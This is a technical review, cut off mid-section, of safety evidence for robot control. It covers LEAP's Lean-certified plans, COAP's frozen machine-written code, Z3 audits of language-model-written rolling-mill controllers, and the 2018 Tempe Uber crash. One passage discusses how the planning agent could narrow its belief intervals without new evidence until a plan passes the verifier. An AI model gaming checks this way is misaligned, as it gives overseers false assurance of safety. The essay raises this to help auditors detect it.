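The robot doesn't know θ. It has beliefs, each of which puts one quantity in an interval and records the evidence for it. The set Θ contains every scene that is consistent with all the intervals. A motion is safe to rely on if it is valid in every one of those scenes, so Fan and colleagues define the robust feasible set as the intersection

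F_rob = ⋂ F(θ), taken over all θ in Θ.

A grasp that works when the mug is at the left end of its position interval but misses when the mug is at the right end belongs to some of the sets F(θ) but not to F_rob. In the control loop's notation, LEAP replaces the single estimate ŝ with a set of possible scenes, so the guarantee depends on whether the true scene is in that set.

The library of laws contains no numbers. Masses, friction coefficients and tolerances come in as beliefs or as values with units. Experts can therefore check the laws once, and an auditor of a particular task can focus on which laws the language model called and which numbers it supplied.

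### Certified and chance-estimated plans

The simplest physics row gives the condition for a pinch grip to hold an object, 2μN ≥ mg. Each of the two pads presses with force N and can carry up to μN through friction, and together they must carry the weight mg. Fan and colleagues' cup example uses a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, a force of at most 15 N, and a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. At the full 15 N, the pads can carry 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 N, which is more than the cup's weight of 3.14 to 3.92 N (taking g = 9.81 m/s²).

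The verifier uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of 2μN − mg directly from the range of m. The range is 11.08 to 11.86 N, and since the lower end is positive, the row holds for every mass in the interval. The verifier does the same for every row, over the whole of Θ and the whole execution set, in exact integer arithmetic. If no lower bound is negative, the plan is "robustly certified". On request, Lean's kernel also checks a theorem that every row holds.

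These bounds are conservative. If m appears twice in a formula, plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, so m − m comes out as −0.08 to 0.08 kg instead of zero. A negative bound therefore means that the verifier could not certify the plan, though the plan may still be fine.

When the intervals are too wide for a certificate, LEAP uses sampling instead. It draws scenes from the beliefs and counts those in which every row holds. If 190 of 200 samples pass, the estimate is 95%, and the Wilson confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. Fan and colleagues call such a plan "chance-estimated". For each episode, the developer decides whether the robot may run only certified plans or also chance-estimated plans above some threshold.

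A reviewer should treat a certificate very differently from a chance estimate, since the certificate covers every scene that the beliefs allow, while the estimate rests on a sample of them. But both depend on the same beliefs, so if the cup's true mass is outside the interval, neither the proof nor the 95% estimate is informative about the real cup.

### From camera images to intervals

LEAP's beliefs about geometry begin with two neural networks. The first, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in the image. It scores each outline by multiplying the estimated probability that the image contains such an object by the estimated probability that the outlined object is one, given that the image contains any. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that the task is inherently ambiguous, since "mouse" may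 mean an animal or a device, and people disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. Such boundaries affect grasping, because leaving the handle out of a mug's outline shifts the mug's estimated centre.

The second network estimates distance, although LEAP can use stereo depth instead. *Depth Anything 3*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes a network that outputs, for each pixel, a depth D and a ray with origin t and direction d. The corresponding point in space is P = t + D·d. During training, Lin and colleagues divide all true distances in a scene by a common scale, so this part of the training teaches the network the scene's shape but not its size in metres. LEAP therefore records whether a depth map is aligned to known camera positions, in metres by the model's estimate alone, or only relative. If the scale is off by 5%, a mug 60 cm away appears 3 cm too near or too far,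 which is more than the 1 to 2 cm that Fan and colleagues give as an example of a valid range for a grasp point on a handle.

Depth Anything 3 also outputs a confidence c for each pixel. Its training penalty includes the term c·e − λ log c, where e is the error at that pixel and λ is a constant. For a given e, this term is smallest at c = λ/e, so the network learns to output high confidence where errors were small in training. c is therefore a learned estimate of the typical error, but a certificate needs a bound on the largest error.

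Neither network outputs the intervals that the verifier uses. The language-model agent does that. It queries the images and depth maps for measurements, such as the plane of the table or the circle of a rim, decides which detection is which object, and chooses how wide to make each interval. Fan and colleagues do not report how often the resulting intervals contain the true values. (Conformal bounds, which come up in the TaxiNet case, set the width from measured errors.)

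The agent also has an incentive to choose intervals that are too narrow, because a wide interval is more likely to contain the truth but makes a certificate harder to obtain. When no plan passes, LEAP identifies the rows and beliefs responsible. The agent may then observe more or revise its beliefs, but it may not change the goal rows. A second look at the cup can justify narrowing an interval, but nothing in the published design seems to stop the agent from narrowing it until the plan passes, without any new evidence. Fan and colleagues report no such case, but an auditor could look for one by comparing the log of belief changes with the log of observations.

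Intervals cannot account for some perception errors. If the agent picks the wrong cup, every interval may be accurate for that cup. If the cameras miss an object entirely, there is no belief about it to widen. This is a practical problem with glass. *StereoPolicy* (2026) reports that a glass cup can partly or completely disappear from depth data while a robot lifts it, and its own method, which avoids reconstructing depth, hung up a glass cup in only 3 of 20 trials. *MIR-Depth* (2026) tested several depth methods on the same model of arm as LEAP's cup demonstration and found that errors on transparent objects led to predicted grasps that hit the tabletop. According to *UA-Depth* (2026), uncertainty estimates can be less effective at correcting depth in the regions where the sensor is biased, and with stacked glasses a single pixel may have several correct depths.

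### A valid certificate for the wrong cup

The belief about the cup's mass is of a different kind, because a camera cannot weigh the cup. In Fan and colleagues' example, this belief is a prior, meaning a starting assumption. The following illustration shows how such an assumption can fail.

Suppose someone has filled the cup with steel shot, so its mass is 1.6 kg. The pads can still carry 15 N, but the weight is now 15.7 N, so the cup slips. The certificate remains valid because it covers only masses from 0.32 to 0.40 kg and the row holds for all of those, so Lean's kernel would accept the same theorem again even after the cup fell.

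The example needs steel shot because this row has a large margin. At 15 N the grip fails only above about 1.53 kg, so a cup of 0.8 kg, twice the upper limit of the belief, would stay in the gripper. An error in the friction coefficient is a more likely cause of failure. If soap on the glass lowers μ from 0.5 to 0.1, the pads can carry only 3.0 N, which is less than the weight of the lightest cup in the interval.

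Other rows leave much less room for error. Fan and colleagues calculate that filling the cup with water doubles the mass prior, and that a rim grasp must then be 26 mm deep instead of 13 mm to hold the cup level. A handle grasp would need 43 mm of a bar that measures 23 mm. Only a grasp around the side remains valid. If the agent overlooks the water, which is easy to do in a transparent cup, it keeps the lower mass, and the verifier may certify a rim grasp with half the required depth.

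In the actual demonstration, LEAP got this right. With GPT-6 Astra as its agent, it used an AgileX PiPER arm to lift the full cup by the side, while the same model acting directly put the gripper's jaws into the water. But Fan and colleagues call the demonstration a qualitative illustration, because nobody verified it from end to end. A human operator set the grasps for the empty cup. For the full cup, Lean checked a 3 cm lift. The operator then set a 6 cm lift and the opening of the jaws, and Lean checked neither.

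### Results on robots and in simulation

| Test | Size | LEAP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a ball in a bowl, then the bowl on a plate (real robot) | 15 rollouts | 13 successes | GPT-6 Astra: 5 |
| Predict whether a recorded motion will succeed | 30 recordings | 30 right | GPT-6 Astra: 2 |
| LIBERO-PRO (simulated) | 200 instances | 95.0% with one replan | Claude Opus 5.5: 48.0% |
| RoboDojo (simulated, two arms) | 420 episodes | 73.8% | COAP: 70.2% |
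| RoboCasa365 (simulated kitchens) | 2,500 rollouts | 90.1% | HexaShell: 85.6% |

On the real robot, Fan and colleagues ran three versions of the task, with a tennis ball, a baseball and a golf ball, five times each. GPT-6 Astra, which chose one gripper position per model call, never succeeded with the baseball. The difference between LEAP and GPT-6 Astra is large, but with only 15 rollouts, LEAP's true success rate could be between about 60% and 98%. LEAP's default agent is Claude Opus 5.5, so the difference may also come partly from the models rather than the methods.

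The judging experiment used 30 motions that people had recorded by steering the arm, half of them successful. LEAP checked each recording against its Lean conditions before the robot replayed it and judged all 30 correctly. GPT-6 Astra judged only 2 correctly, which is very strange, because reversing each of its answers would have scored 28. Something systematic must have gone wrong, and Fan and colleagues don't explain it. LEAP's result is strong compared with the 15 that calling every motion a success would have scored, and the comparison with Astra adds little to it.

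LIBERO-PRO moves objects and changes tasks so that a robot can't succeed by repeating memorised motions. Here Claude Opus 5.5 is the model on both sides. Acting directly, it succeeded in 48.0% of instances. With LEAP it reached 61.5% when it had one execution, and 95.0% when it could observe again and replan once. PyRUA-Lean, a system that writes Python and can call a trained robot policy, reached 87.0%. (The direct model's scores include 56.5% on a suite of 50 instances, which 50 single runs cannot produce, so that baseline must rest on some other count.)

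Most of LEAP's gain therefore came with the second attempt, which corrected 67 of 77 failures. A second attempt is useful for a robot that moves toys, but it counts in a safety case only if the first failure does no harm. Fan and colleagues compare complete systems, so their results also don't show how much the checking contributes.

RoboDojo provides the most relevant evidence, because there LEAP ran only plans with a kernel-checked certificate. It succeeded in 310 of 420 episodes, the best result on the benchmark. However, its lead over COAP, which uses no trained model at run time, is within the statistical error, and the competitors' scores come from a public leaderboard or their own developers. For a safety case, the 110 failures are more informative than the ranking. An episode counted as a failure if LEAP found no plan it could certify, or if it ran certified plans and the task still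 went wrong. Fan and colleagues don't separate the two, so the share of episodes that failed despite certified plans could be anywhere between zero and 26%.

### What a certificate leaves out

Fan and colleagues list four things that a certificate doesn't cover. The examples and the evidence in this table are additions:

| Outside the certificate | Example with the cup | Evidence that would help |
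|---|---|---|
| Whether the beliefs contain the true scene | There is water in the cup | Measured rates at which intervals contain the true value |
| Whether the robot follows its commands | A worn joint overshoots | Tracking tests on that arm |
| Whether the rows hold between checked points | The cup tilts too far between two waypoints | A bound on the motion between them |
| Whether contact follows the chosen laws | A soft pad twists under load | Grasp tests on real objects |

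Engineers know how to collect evidence for the last three. The first is the perception problem again, but in a form that is easier to check, because a reviewer can at least read "0.32 to 0.40 kg" and weigh the cup.

Each plan includes a record of its rows and beliefs, and Fan and colleagues conclude that a later failure "can be traced either to the specification or to the world that it describes". This is partly right. If the cup slips, an investigator can use the record to immediately rule out the possibility that the solver picked a motion that broke the stated rules.

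The remaining explanations include a heavier cup, soapy glass, a weak gripper motor and a missing row about acceleration, and the record looks the same in all four cases. To choose between them, someone has to weigh the cup, test the pads and measure the force, and on a busy factory floor the cup may be gone by then. The two categories also overlap. The agent wrote the mass interval, so it is part of the specification, but an interval that excludes the real mass is wrong because of a fact about the world. The cause could be the depth network, a mistaken identification or an interval that was too narrow, and each needs a different repair.

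There is some evidence that tracing works when an independent record exists. Fan and colleagues converted recorded robot episodes from the AgiBot dataset into Lean conditions and checked whether the recorded motions satisfied them. They attributed all 58 rejections to a cause: 15 corrupt recordings, 40 values out of range and 3 annotation offsets. In one corrupt recording, the robot's wrist position rose 20.4 cm between two frames while the camera image stayed the same. Of the 58 episodes, 28 had video, and in all 28 the robot had completed its task. The failed condition led to the problem, and the video, where it existed, showed what had really happened. A comparable breakdown of the failures on RoboDojo, LIBERO-PRO or the real robot would have tested directly whether tracing works, but they do not publish one.

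### Who reviews the specification

De Moura argues that the software that verifies must be separate from the AI that generates. In LEAP, the verifier is separate, but the same language model writes the rows and the beliefs that the verifier applies. LEAP adds no rows of its own, so if the agent writes no condition about a person's hand on the table, the certificate doesn't cover hands. If someone says "Pick up the mug" without mentioning that it is full of coffee, a goal row that requires only a lifted mug will allow motions that spill the coffee.

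LIMP shows its user an English description of the formula before the robot moves. Fan and colleagues describe no such step, and few users could read the Lean code themselves. Other models could read it instead. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each containing an English requirement and a formal version that may not match it. In the part that uses Dafny, another verification language, all 182 faulty specifications pass the verifier. One is supposed to describe removing the first element of a list but describes removing the last.

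Their tool uses two models. One translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that translation with the requirement. Its accuracy, averaged across correct and faulty specifications, is 88% to 93% depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that sees both the requirement and the specification. But a safety reviewer cares most about catching the faulty ones. On Lean, the tool caught 88.4% of those, while a single model with a checklist of typical mismatches caught 95.9% but raised more false alarms. The Lean examples are also competition mathematics, which is very different from reasoning about mugs.

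*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a different check. A model formalises the request separately in two specially designed languages, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch many mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch the omission of the coffee, because the coffee isn't in the request and both versions may leave it out.

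Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user knows what the request meant. He recommends testing specifications on examples to check that they accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour. Expert reviewers had rated one Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong", but an automated test showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

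LEAP is well suited to such tests because it can check any recorded motion. The judging experiment was in effect one such test, with 15 successful motions that the conditions should accept and 15 failures that they should reject. The AgiBot data mostly test acceptance. In three tasks, the Lean conditions accepted at least 99.5% of unseen successful recordings. Two other tasks required an estimate of a container's size. When that estimate came from only three recordings, acceptance was 87.3% and 66.7%. With 100 recordings, acceptance rose to about 98% in both tasks. On episodes of one task with different objects, acceptance was 88.2% because the container estimate no longer fitted.

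A test of this kind needs recordings and time, and a robot that writes new conditions for every instruction has neither when the instruction arrives. A developer with a fixed list of tasks could freeze the conditions for each task in advance, after people have reviewed and tested them. The agent would still have to fill in the intervals at run time.

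## COAP: frozen code with no trained model at run time

Code-Only-as-Policy (COAP), from October 2026, needs no trained model while the robot is working, whereas LEAP needs a language model and, in its standard form, two neural networks. In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a library of ordinary programs in advance and then froze the code. The robot runs only this code, which also handles perception, using conventional image processing. In the notation of the control loop, both h and π are programs that a reviewer can read line by line.

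The paper's title refers to Alan Turing's model of a computer, a machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. The tape stands for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and the rules stand for the code. If someone rearranges the objects, only the tape changes, so one program should work for every arrangement.

### What the program stores

At each step the program receives the instruction, three colour images (one from a head camera and two from the wrists), the joint angles and the positions of the grippers. It gets no depth data. From these inputs it maintains three groups of variables:

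- Environment state: the position, size and category of each object, and relations such as one object resting on another. Each record includes the source, time and error of the measurement.
- Robot state: joint angles, gripper positions and openings, and the positions that each arm can reach.
- Task state: the current stage, the number of retries and anything the robot has to remember.

In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with identical cups and then uncovers them in a given order. Once the third cup is down, no cube is visible, but the program has already stored each colour with its position, so it can look up which cup to lift next. The program succeeded in all 150 test episodes. A vision-language-action model may also learn such a task, but a reviewer couldn't point to where it stores the colours.

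### One measurement, step by step

COAP locates an object on the table as follows:

1. It projects a 3D model of the robot into the image, using the measured joint angles, and ignores the pixels that the robot covers.
2. It marks the remaining pixels that differ from the table's colour. A connected region of such pixels becomes a candidate object if its lower edge rests on the table.
3. It takes a pixel on the region's boundary and works out where the line of sight through that pixel meets the table.
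4. It places the known 3D shape of the object near that point, tries different positions and rotations, and keeps the one that overlaps the region most.
5. It stores the category, position, rotation, size and a confidence value. If the arm later hides the object, the record keeps the last measured position.

The third step uses a short formula. If the camera is at c, the line of sight has direction d, and the table is at height z₀, the point is

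p = c + λd, with λ = (z₀ − c_z)/d_z.

Suppose the camera is 0.80 m above the table, at (0, 0, 0.80), and d is (0.30, 0.10, −0.50). Then λ is 1.6 and p is (0.48, 0.16, 0), or 48 cm forward and 16 cm to the side. If the table is actually 1 cm higher than the code assumes, the correct λ is 1.58, and the estimate is off by about 6 mm. That error may not matter for picking up a cup, but it would matter for inserting a key. For tasks that need millimetre accuracy, COAP measures the object again with a wrist camera before the final approach.

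A reviewer can analyse every step this way. An object the same colour as the table would leave no region in step 2. A faulty joint sensor would shift the mask in step 1, so part of the robot's arm could become a candidate object.

### Tracing a failure to a variable

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of the code, ran the tests and did the debugging without human involvement. After a failed development run, an agent reads the recorded state and looks for the variable or rule that caused the failure. During development, it can also compare the measured state with the simulator's true state.

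In one run, a bowl held by its rim slipped when the arm carried it quickly. One new line of code limited the speed for rim grasps, and the bowl stayed in the gripper. In another run, the robot missed a small watch because a fixed size threshold filtered it out, and the fix was to calculate the threshold from the measured state. In a third run, the program's check found that a cube was still turned the wrong way, but the push function stopped after one push. Each cause is in a different part of the code, and an engineer can see from the record which part to repair.

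This is more specific than LEAP's distinction between the specification and the world, but it depends heavily on the simulator. If a cup's recorded position is 48 cm and its position in the simulator is 52 cm, the measurement is wrong. On a real robot, the recorded position would still be 48 cm, and someone would have to measure the cup to find the error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a trace contains what the program measured, which may differ from what happened, and they checked their examples against video.

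Some failures also go undetected. Among validation episodes in which something went wrong, the program tried another method in 34%, ended the episode and gave a reason in 42%, and reported nothing in 22%. A safety case would have to treat the undetected failures separately, because the program can't put the robot in a safe state in response to a failure it hasn't detected.

### Results on RoboDojo

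Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Hu and colleagues compared COAP with the 23 strongest entries on its public leaderboard at the time:

| Category | Tasks | COAP | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6 | 89.9% | 50.3% |
| Precision | 8 | 75.1% | 33.5% |
| Open instructions | 8 | 64.1% | 31.0% |
| Generalisation | 12 | 65.7% | 30.5% |
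| Long tasks | 8 | 56.4% | 43.4% |
| Overall | 42 | 70.24% | 31.38% |

COAP's overall success rate, slightly below LEAP's 73.8%, is the average of its rates in the five categories. Averaged over the 42 tasks instead, it is about 69%. The comparison makes COAP look better than it is on open instructions. Chen and colleagues supply no training data for those tasks because they want to test whether a robot can apply its skills to new instructions, but COAP has a program written specifically for seven of the eight.

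A safety case would make a separate claim for each task, and COAP's results varied widely between tasks. COAP succeeded in every episode of five tasks, but in only 0.7% of episodes when packing objects into a box. It never finished organising a table, and for two tasks the agents produced no working program. Even with no failures in 150 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

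In the generalisation tasks, half of the layouts keep the standard scene and the other half change the background, lighting, clutter and target objects. COAP succeeded in 77.3% of the standard layouts and 54.1% of the randomised ones. Overfitting to particular layouts doesn't explain much of this gap, since the success rate on standard layouts across all tasks with a program was 76.7% in validation and 74.9% in the final test. The change in appearance seems to be the main problem. The operating domain in a safety case therefore has to specify the table, the lighting and the objects, as it would for a neural network.

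Hu and colleagues also ran the same program on two kinds of input. It succeeded in 63% of episodes with the state that COAP measured from images, and in 83% with the true state from the simulator. (The 63% doesn't match the overall score because this was a separate comparison.) Better measurement could therefore raise the success rate by up to 20 percentage points, but the remaining 17% of episodes failed even with the correct state. A developer can run this test on any system that keeps ŝ separate from the policy to measure how much of the failure rate comes from perception.

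In a separate analysis, Hu and colleagues classified failed episodes by the smallest change that would have prevented them. Perception and contact errors made up 62%, and incomplete or badly designed logic made up 37%. Hu and colleagues count both perception and contact errors as limits of state measurement, but the two need different evidence. Mistaking a dartboard for a headset is a perception error. Dropping a shirt because the soft cloth slips is a contact error, and a perfect camera might not prevent it.

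### The price of doing without a trained model

All of these results come from simulation, where COAP has information that a real robot would often lack. RoboDojo publishes the camera parameters, the 3D models of the robot, the shapes of the objects and the height of the table, and the code uses them as constants. Hu and colleagues call this a major limitation. On a real robot, someone would have to measure these values and retune the grip widths and carrying speeds.

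A factory that handles a few known parts under fixed cameras could probably supply the constants, but a household robot can't have a 3D model of every mug it might encounter. Even in a factory, the constants can go out of date, like the design file in the Bosch example. If a supplier changes a part, step 4 will fit the old shape to the new outline.

Code developed in simulation may also fail completely on a real robot. In an experiment in *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), by the ACE-CaP Team, an agent wrote a program to plug in a charger, refined it in simulation and transferred it to the robot. The program failed in all 30 trials, each time before grasping the plug. The simulated images had been cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real sensor's blind region at close range. Another agent developed its program on the real robot with simulation available, and that program succeeded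 in all 30 trials. The difference is very large, but the team made only one development run of each kind, so the comparison is anecdotal.

Real robots can nevertheless do without neural networks at run time. In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 demonstrations of each task and had it write programs that use classical image processing. The programs succeeded in 84.7% of real-robot trials across 15 tasks, including folding towels and inserting batteries. A trained policy, π0.5, reached 41.7% after fine-tuning on the same tasks. The programs were also short, with a median of 320 lines on a separate simulated benchmark.

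These programs contain numbers fitted to demonstrations, including colour thresholds, image templates and coefficients that convert visual features into motion. A reviewer can read a colour threshold and see what it does, but a matrix of motion coefficients is closer to a very small trained model. When the task was inserting a small pin, the program never succeeded with one demonstration, but it succeeded in 50% of trials with 10 demonstrations and 95% with 50. The demonstrations are therefore part of the evidence, and a reviewer would need to know which conditions they covered.

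The towel program shows how narrow those conditions can be. The agent wrote it for a dark-blue towel, which the program identified by colour. Folding a light-blue towel required another demonstration and new code that separated the towel from the background instead. The revised program could also fold a previously unseen green towel. Because the code is readable, a reviewer could have spotted the dependence on colour in advance and either limited the operating domain to dark-blue towels or asked for a better method.

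### What a reviewer gains

With COAP, a reviewer can trace a requirement through the perception software, which a neural network doesn't allow. For example, if small objects must appear in the state, the reviewer can find the functions that produce object records and the threshold that would remove a small object such as a watch. The reviewer can also test each function separately.

Changes are also easier to control. When a new task needs a new behaviour, the agents add an option that is off by default, so programs that don't use it follow the same path through the code as before. After Hu and colleagues added several tasks this way, the success rate on old tasks with unchanged code was 79.9%, compared with 78.4% before. Their test could have missed a change of less than about 4 percentage points, but a reviewer can also check that the old path is the same, and retraining a network offers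 no comparable assurance.

Reading the code can't show that it measures the world correctly, though. Step 2 replaces "an object on the table" with "a region that differs from the table's colour". The rule is precise, but someone still has to argue that it captures every relevant object in the operating domain, and the evidence for that consists of tests. A person's hand on the table would probably produce a region, but if no module in the library has a shape for hands, the region would match nothing and yield no object record. A rule about keeping away from hands would then not be triggered, even though the code worked exactly as written.

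The amount of code is another obstacle. COAP's library and task programs total about 66,000 lines, which would take one person 330 hours to read once at 200 lines an hour. All tasks share a core of only about 14,000 lines, so someone reviewing a single task could read much less, though the work would still be substantial. COAP replaces a component that nobody can review with code that people can review with considerable effort, but Hu and colleagues report no such human review.

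### Programs that call separate perception software

Unlike COAP, most code policies use trained models at run time. In *Code as Policies* (2023), Jacky Liang and colleagues had a language model write a robot program that called ready-made functions for perception and motion. The perception functions used trained object detectors, so only part of the system was open to review. The language model also wrote the program when the instruction arrived, which left little time to review it.

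In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 12 language models on seven simulated tasks. The programs either received the true positions of the objects or had to obtain them from camera images and depth data through perception modules such as SAM 3, which also outlines objects for LEAP. On average, programs succeeded more often when they received the true positions. As with COAP, the comparison separates mistakes in the program from mistakes in perception.

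Fu and colleagues used this separation when they trained a small language model to write better programs. During training they gave its programs the true state, because noisy perception can make a correct program fail, and the model would then learn from a misleading result. The trained model's programs still worked with real perception on a physical robot, lifting a cube in 84% of trials and stacking cubes in 76%, compared with 24% and 12% before training. Programs written by human experts reached 92% and 84%. Each figure comes from 25 trials.

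Like COAP, ACE-CaP-0 freezes the program before use, but it runs the program on real robots. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one program for each of eight tasks. It could request human demonstrations, and a person could reset the scene at most ten times during its trials. The team then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%). Packing bread was the hardest task, with 25 successes in 30 trials.

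This is the strongest evidence so far that frozen, machine-written programs can work on physical robots, but "frozen" describes only the decision rules. During each trial, the programs call separate perception software for current information about the scene. A safety case would have to name the exact versions of both the program and the perception software.

A possible disadvantage of freezing the program is that no model can step in when something unexpected happens. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this on five RoboDojo tasks, using two language models with the same set of robot tools. Programs that the models wrote in full beforehand succeeded in 24% of episodes, compared with 56% when the models chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one.

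COAP's frozen programs averaged 93.6% on the same five tasks, which seems to weaken the case for keeping a model in the loop. The two experiments used different protocols and gave the robot different information about the objects, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, COAP's result suggests that a program written in advance does badly mainly when nobody has tested and revised it. COAP's agents tested their programs over many rounds and added checks and retries for the failures they found. A developer who wants reviewable code may therefore be able to keep most of the performance by doing more work before deployment.

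### Who checks machine-written code

Before a simulation, COAP's agents test whether the arm can reach every point on the planned path without a collision. They then accept a change only if it increases the number of successful validation episodes by at least a set margin. This rule measures success rather than safety, so a change that made the arm move faster past the edge of a shelf could pass if enough additional episodes succeeded.

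In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, first released in March 2026, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues tried a stricter kind of check on a different machine, a steel rolling mill, which presses a hot slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, a controller decides how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers had a language model write controllers as short Python programs, improve them in a simulator and explain its strategy. They then audited 174 of the programs automatically.

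Part of the audit used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. To prove a property, the audit asks Z3 for an input that violates it. If Z3 establishes that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the permitted range, which no amount of sampling can show. Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers:

- The controller never makes the slab thinner than the target.
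- It never removes more thickness in one pass than the mill allows.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

The proofs are limited in scope. Before each pass, the simulator gives the controller a list of permitted reductions. Z3 couldn't analyze the code that the controllers use to choose from this list, so in effect it proved that every reduction on the list is safe. The simulator enforces the list, and the audit tested on 207 inputs that the controllers choose only from it. This design is sensible, but most of the assurance comes from the list and its enforcement rather than from the machine-written code. The proofs also assume that the program finishes normally, so only the tests checked for crashes.

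Running the audit on so many programs exposed faults in the audit tool. The test inputs didn't match the real simulator, which made 22 controllers appear to violate safety properties or output limits when they hadn't. Those false alarms wasted time, but the faults in the proofs were more dangerous because they gave false assurance.

One property required that a thicker slab get at least as large a reduction, other things being equal. When the tool reached a line of Python that it couldn't translate, it sometimes kept the old value of a variable. As a result, its model of the best controller always gave a reduction of zero. A constant reduction satisfies the property, so Z3 "proved" it. The real controller violates the property, because it removes 2.0 mm from a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm from one that is 7.05 mm thick. The tool produced invalid proofs of this kind for 63 controllers.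 In another check, on waiting times, it compared a formula with itself and so "proved" the property for all 174 controllers.

Siboni and colleagues found and repaired these faults. The corrected tool proves the waiting-time property for 98 controllers and the thickness property for none. Random tests then found 13 controllers that violate the thickness property, but missed the best controller's violation. The error was in the translation from Python to logic, not in Z3's reasoning. LIMP's translation from English and LEAP's Lean conditions have the same weak point. An auditor who accepts a proof about a program therefore also needs evidence that the translator is correct, such as tests on programs known to violate the property.

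The best controller also failed in ways that its proved properties did not cover. In one test outside its usual range, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the mill allowed a reduction of 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish in one pass. The controller then requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated its request until the episode ended. This broke no safety property, because none required progress. In 81 tests within the usual range, the controller also exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple controller written by hand. The audit checked how controllers respond to force, but no property required the resulting force and torque to stay within their limits.

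Extending such an audit to COAP would be difficult. The mill's controllers receive thickness and temperature as numbers, so the audit did not involve images. The translator also can't handle many array operations, which make up much of COAP's perception code. Z3 might still be useful for COAP's decision rules, for example to prove that the arm never exceeds the speed limit while it holds a bowl by the rim. The proof would apply whenever the variable for the grasp type is correct, and the developer would need separate tests to measure how often it is correct.

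## The 2018 Tempe crash: engineered rules acting on unstable classifications

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when readable decision rules act on wrong information. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car was driving itself when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, walked across the road in front of it, pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her continuously from then on. The software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and rules written by engineers acted on each label as designed. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

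The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own developmental driving system. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of what it detected, predicted and planned.

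### The last six seconds

Uber's software combined data from a lidar, radars and cameras to detect objects, and it labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things: a goal typical of the label, such as driving along a lane, and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

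| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Plan and braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | No change |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No change |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | No change |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | No reaction to her |
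| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | No reaction to her |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
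| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | – | – | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car slowed before the alarm because it was preparing for a right turn on its preset route, not in reaction to Herzberg. It had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact. Herzberg was walking from left to right, and the car planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan would have made sense only if she had been standing still.

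### Discarding the tracking history

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions for prediction. Detecting motion takes at least two positions, so each new label left the software without evidence that Herzberg was crossing. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software had some position history again, but it also used the goal assigned to that label, so it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane.

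Herzberg's recent positions alone would probably have been enough to predict her movement, because a straight line through them would have led into the car's path. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, so she was moving at roughly 1.7 m/s, a brisk walk.

The car also had time to act on such a prediction. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and the rate at which it could build up, known as jerk, to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds.

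A design review could have found this fault without examining the classifier. Reviewers routinely ask what a rule does when its input is wrong, late or unstable, and here the answer is in the code. With little effort, testers could also take a recording of someone crossing a road, change the labels at random, and check whether the predicted path still crosses the road. Uber's later software keeps all the earlier positions when a label changes.

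### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

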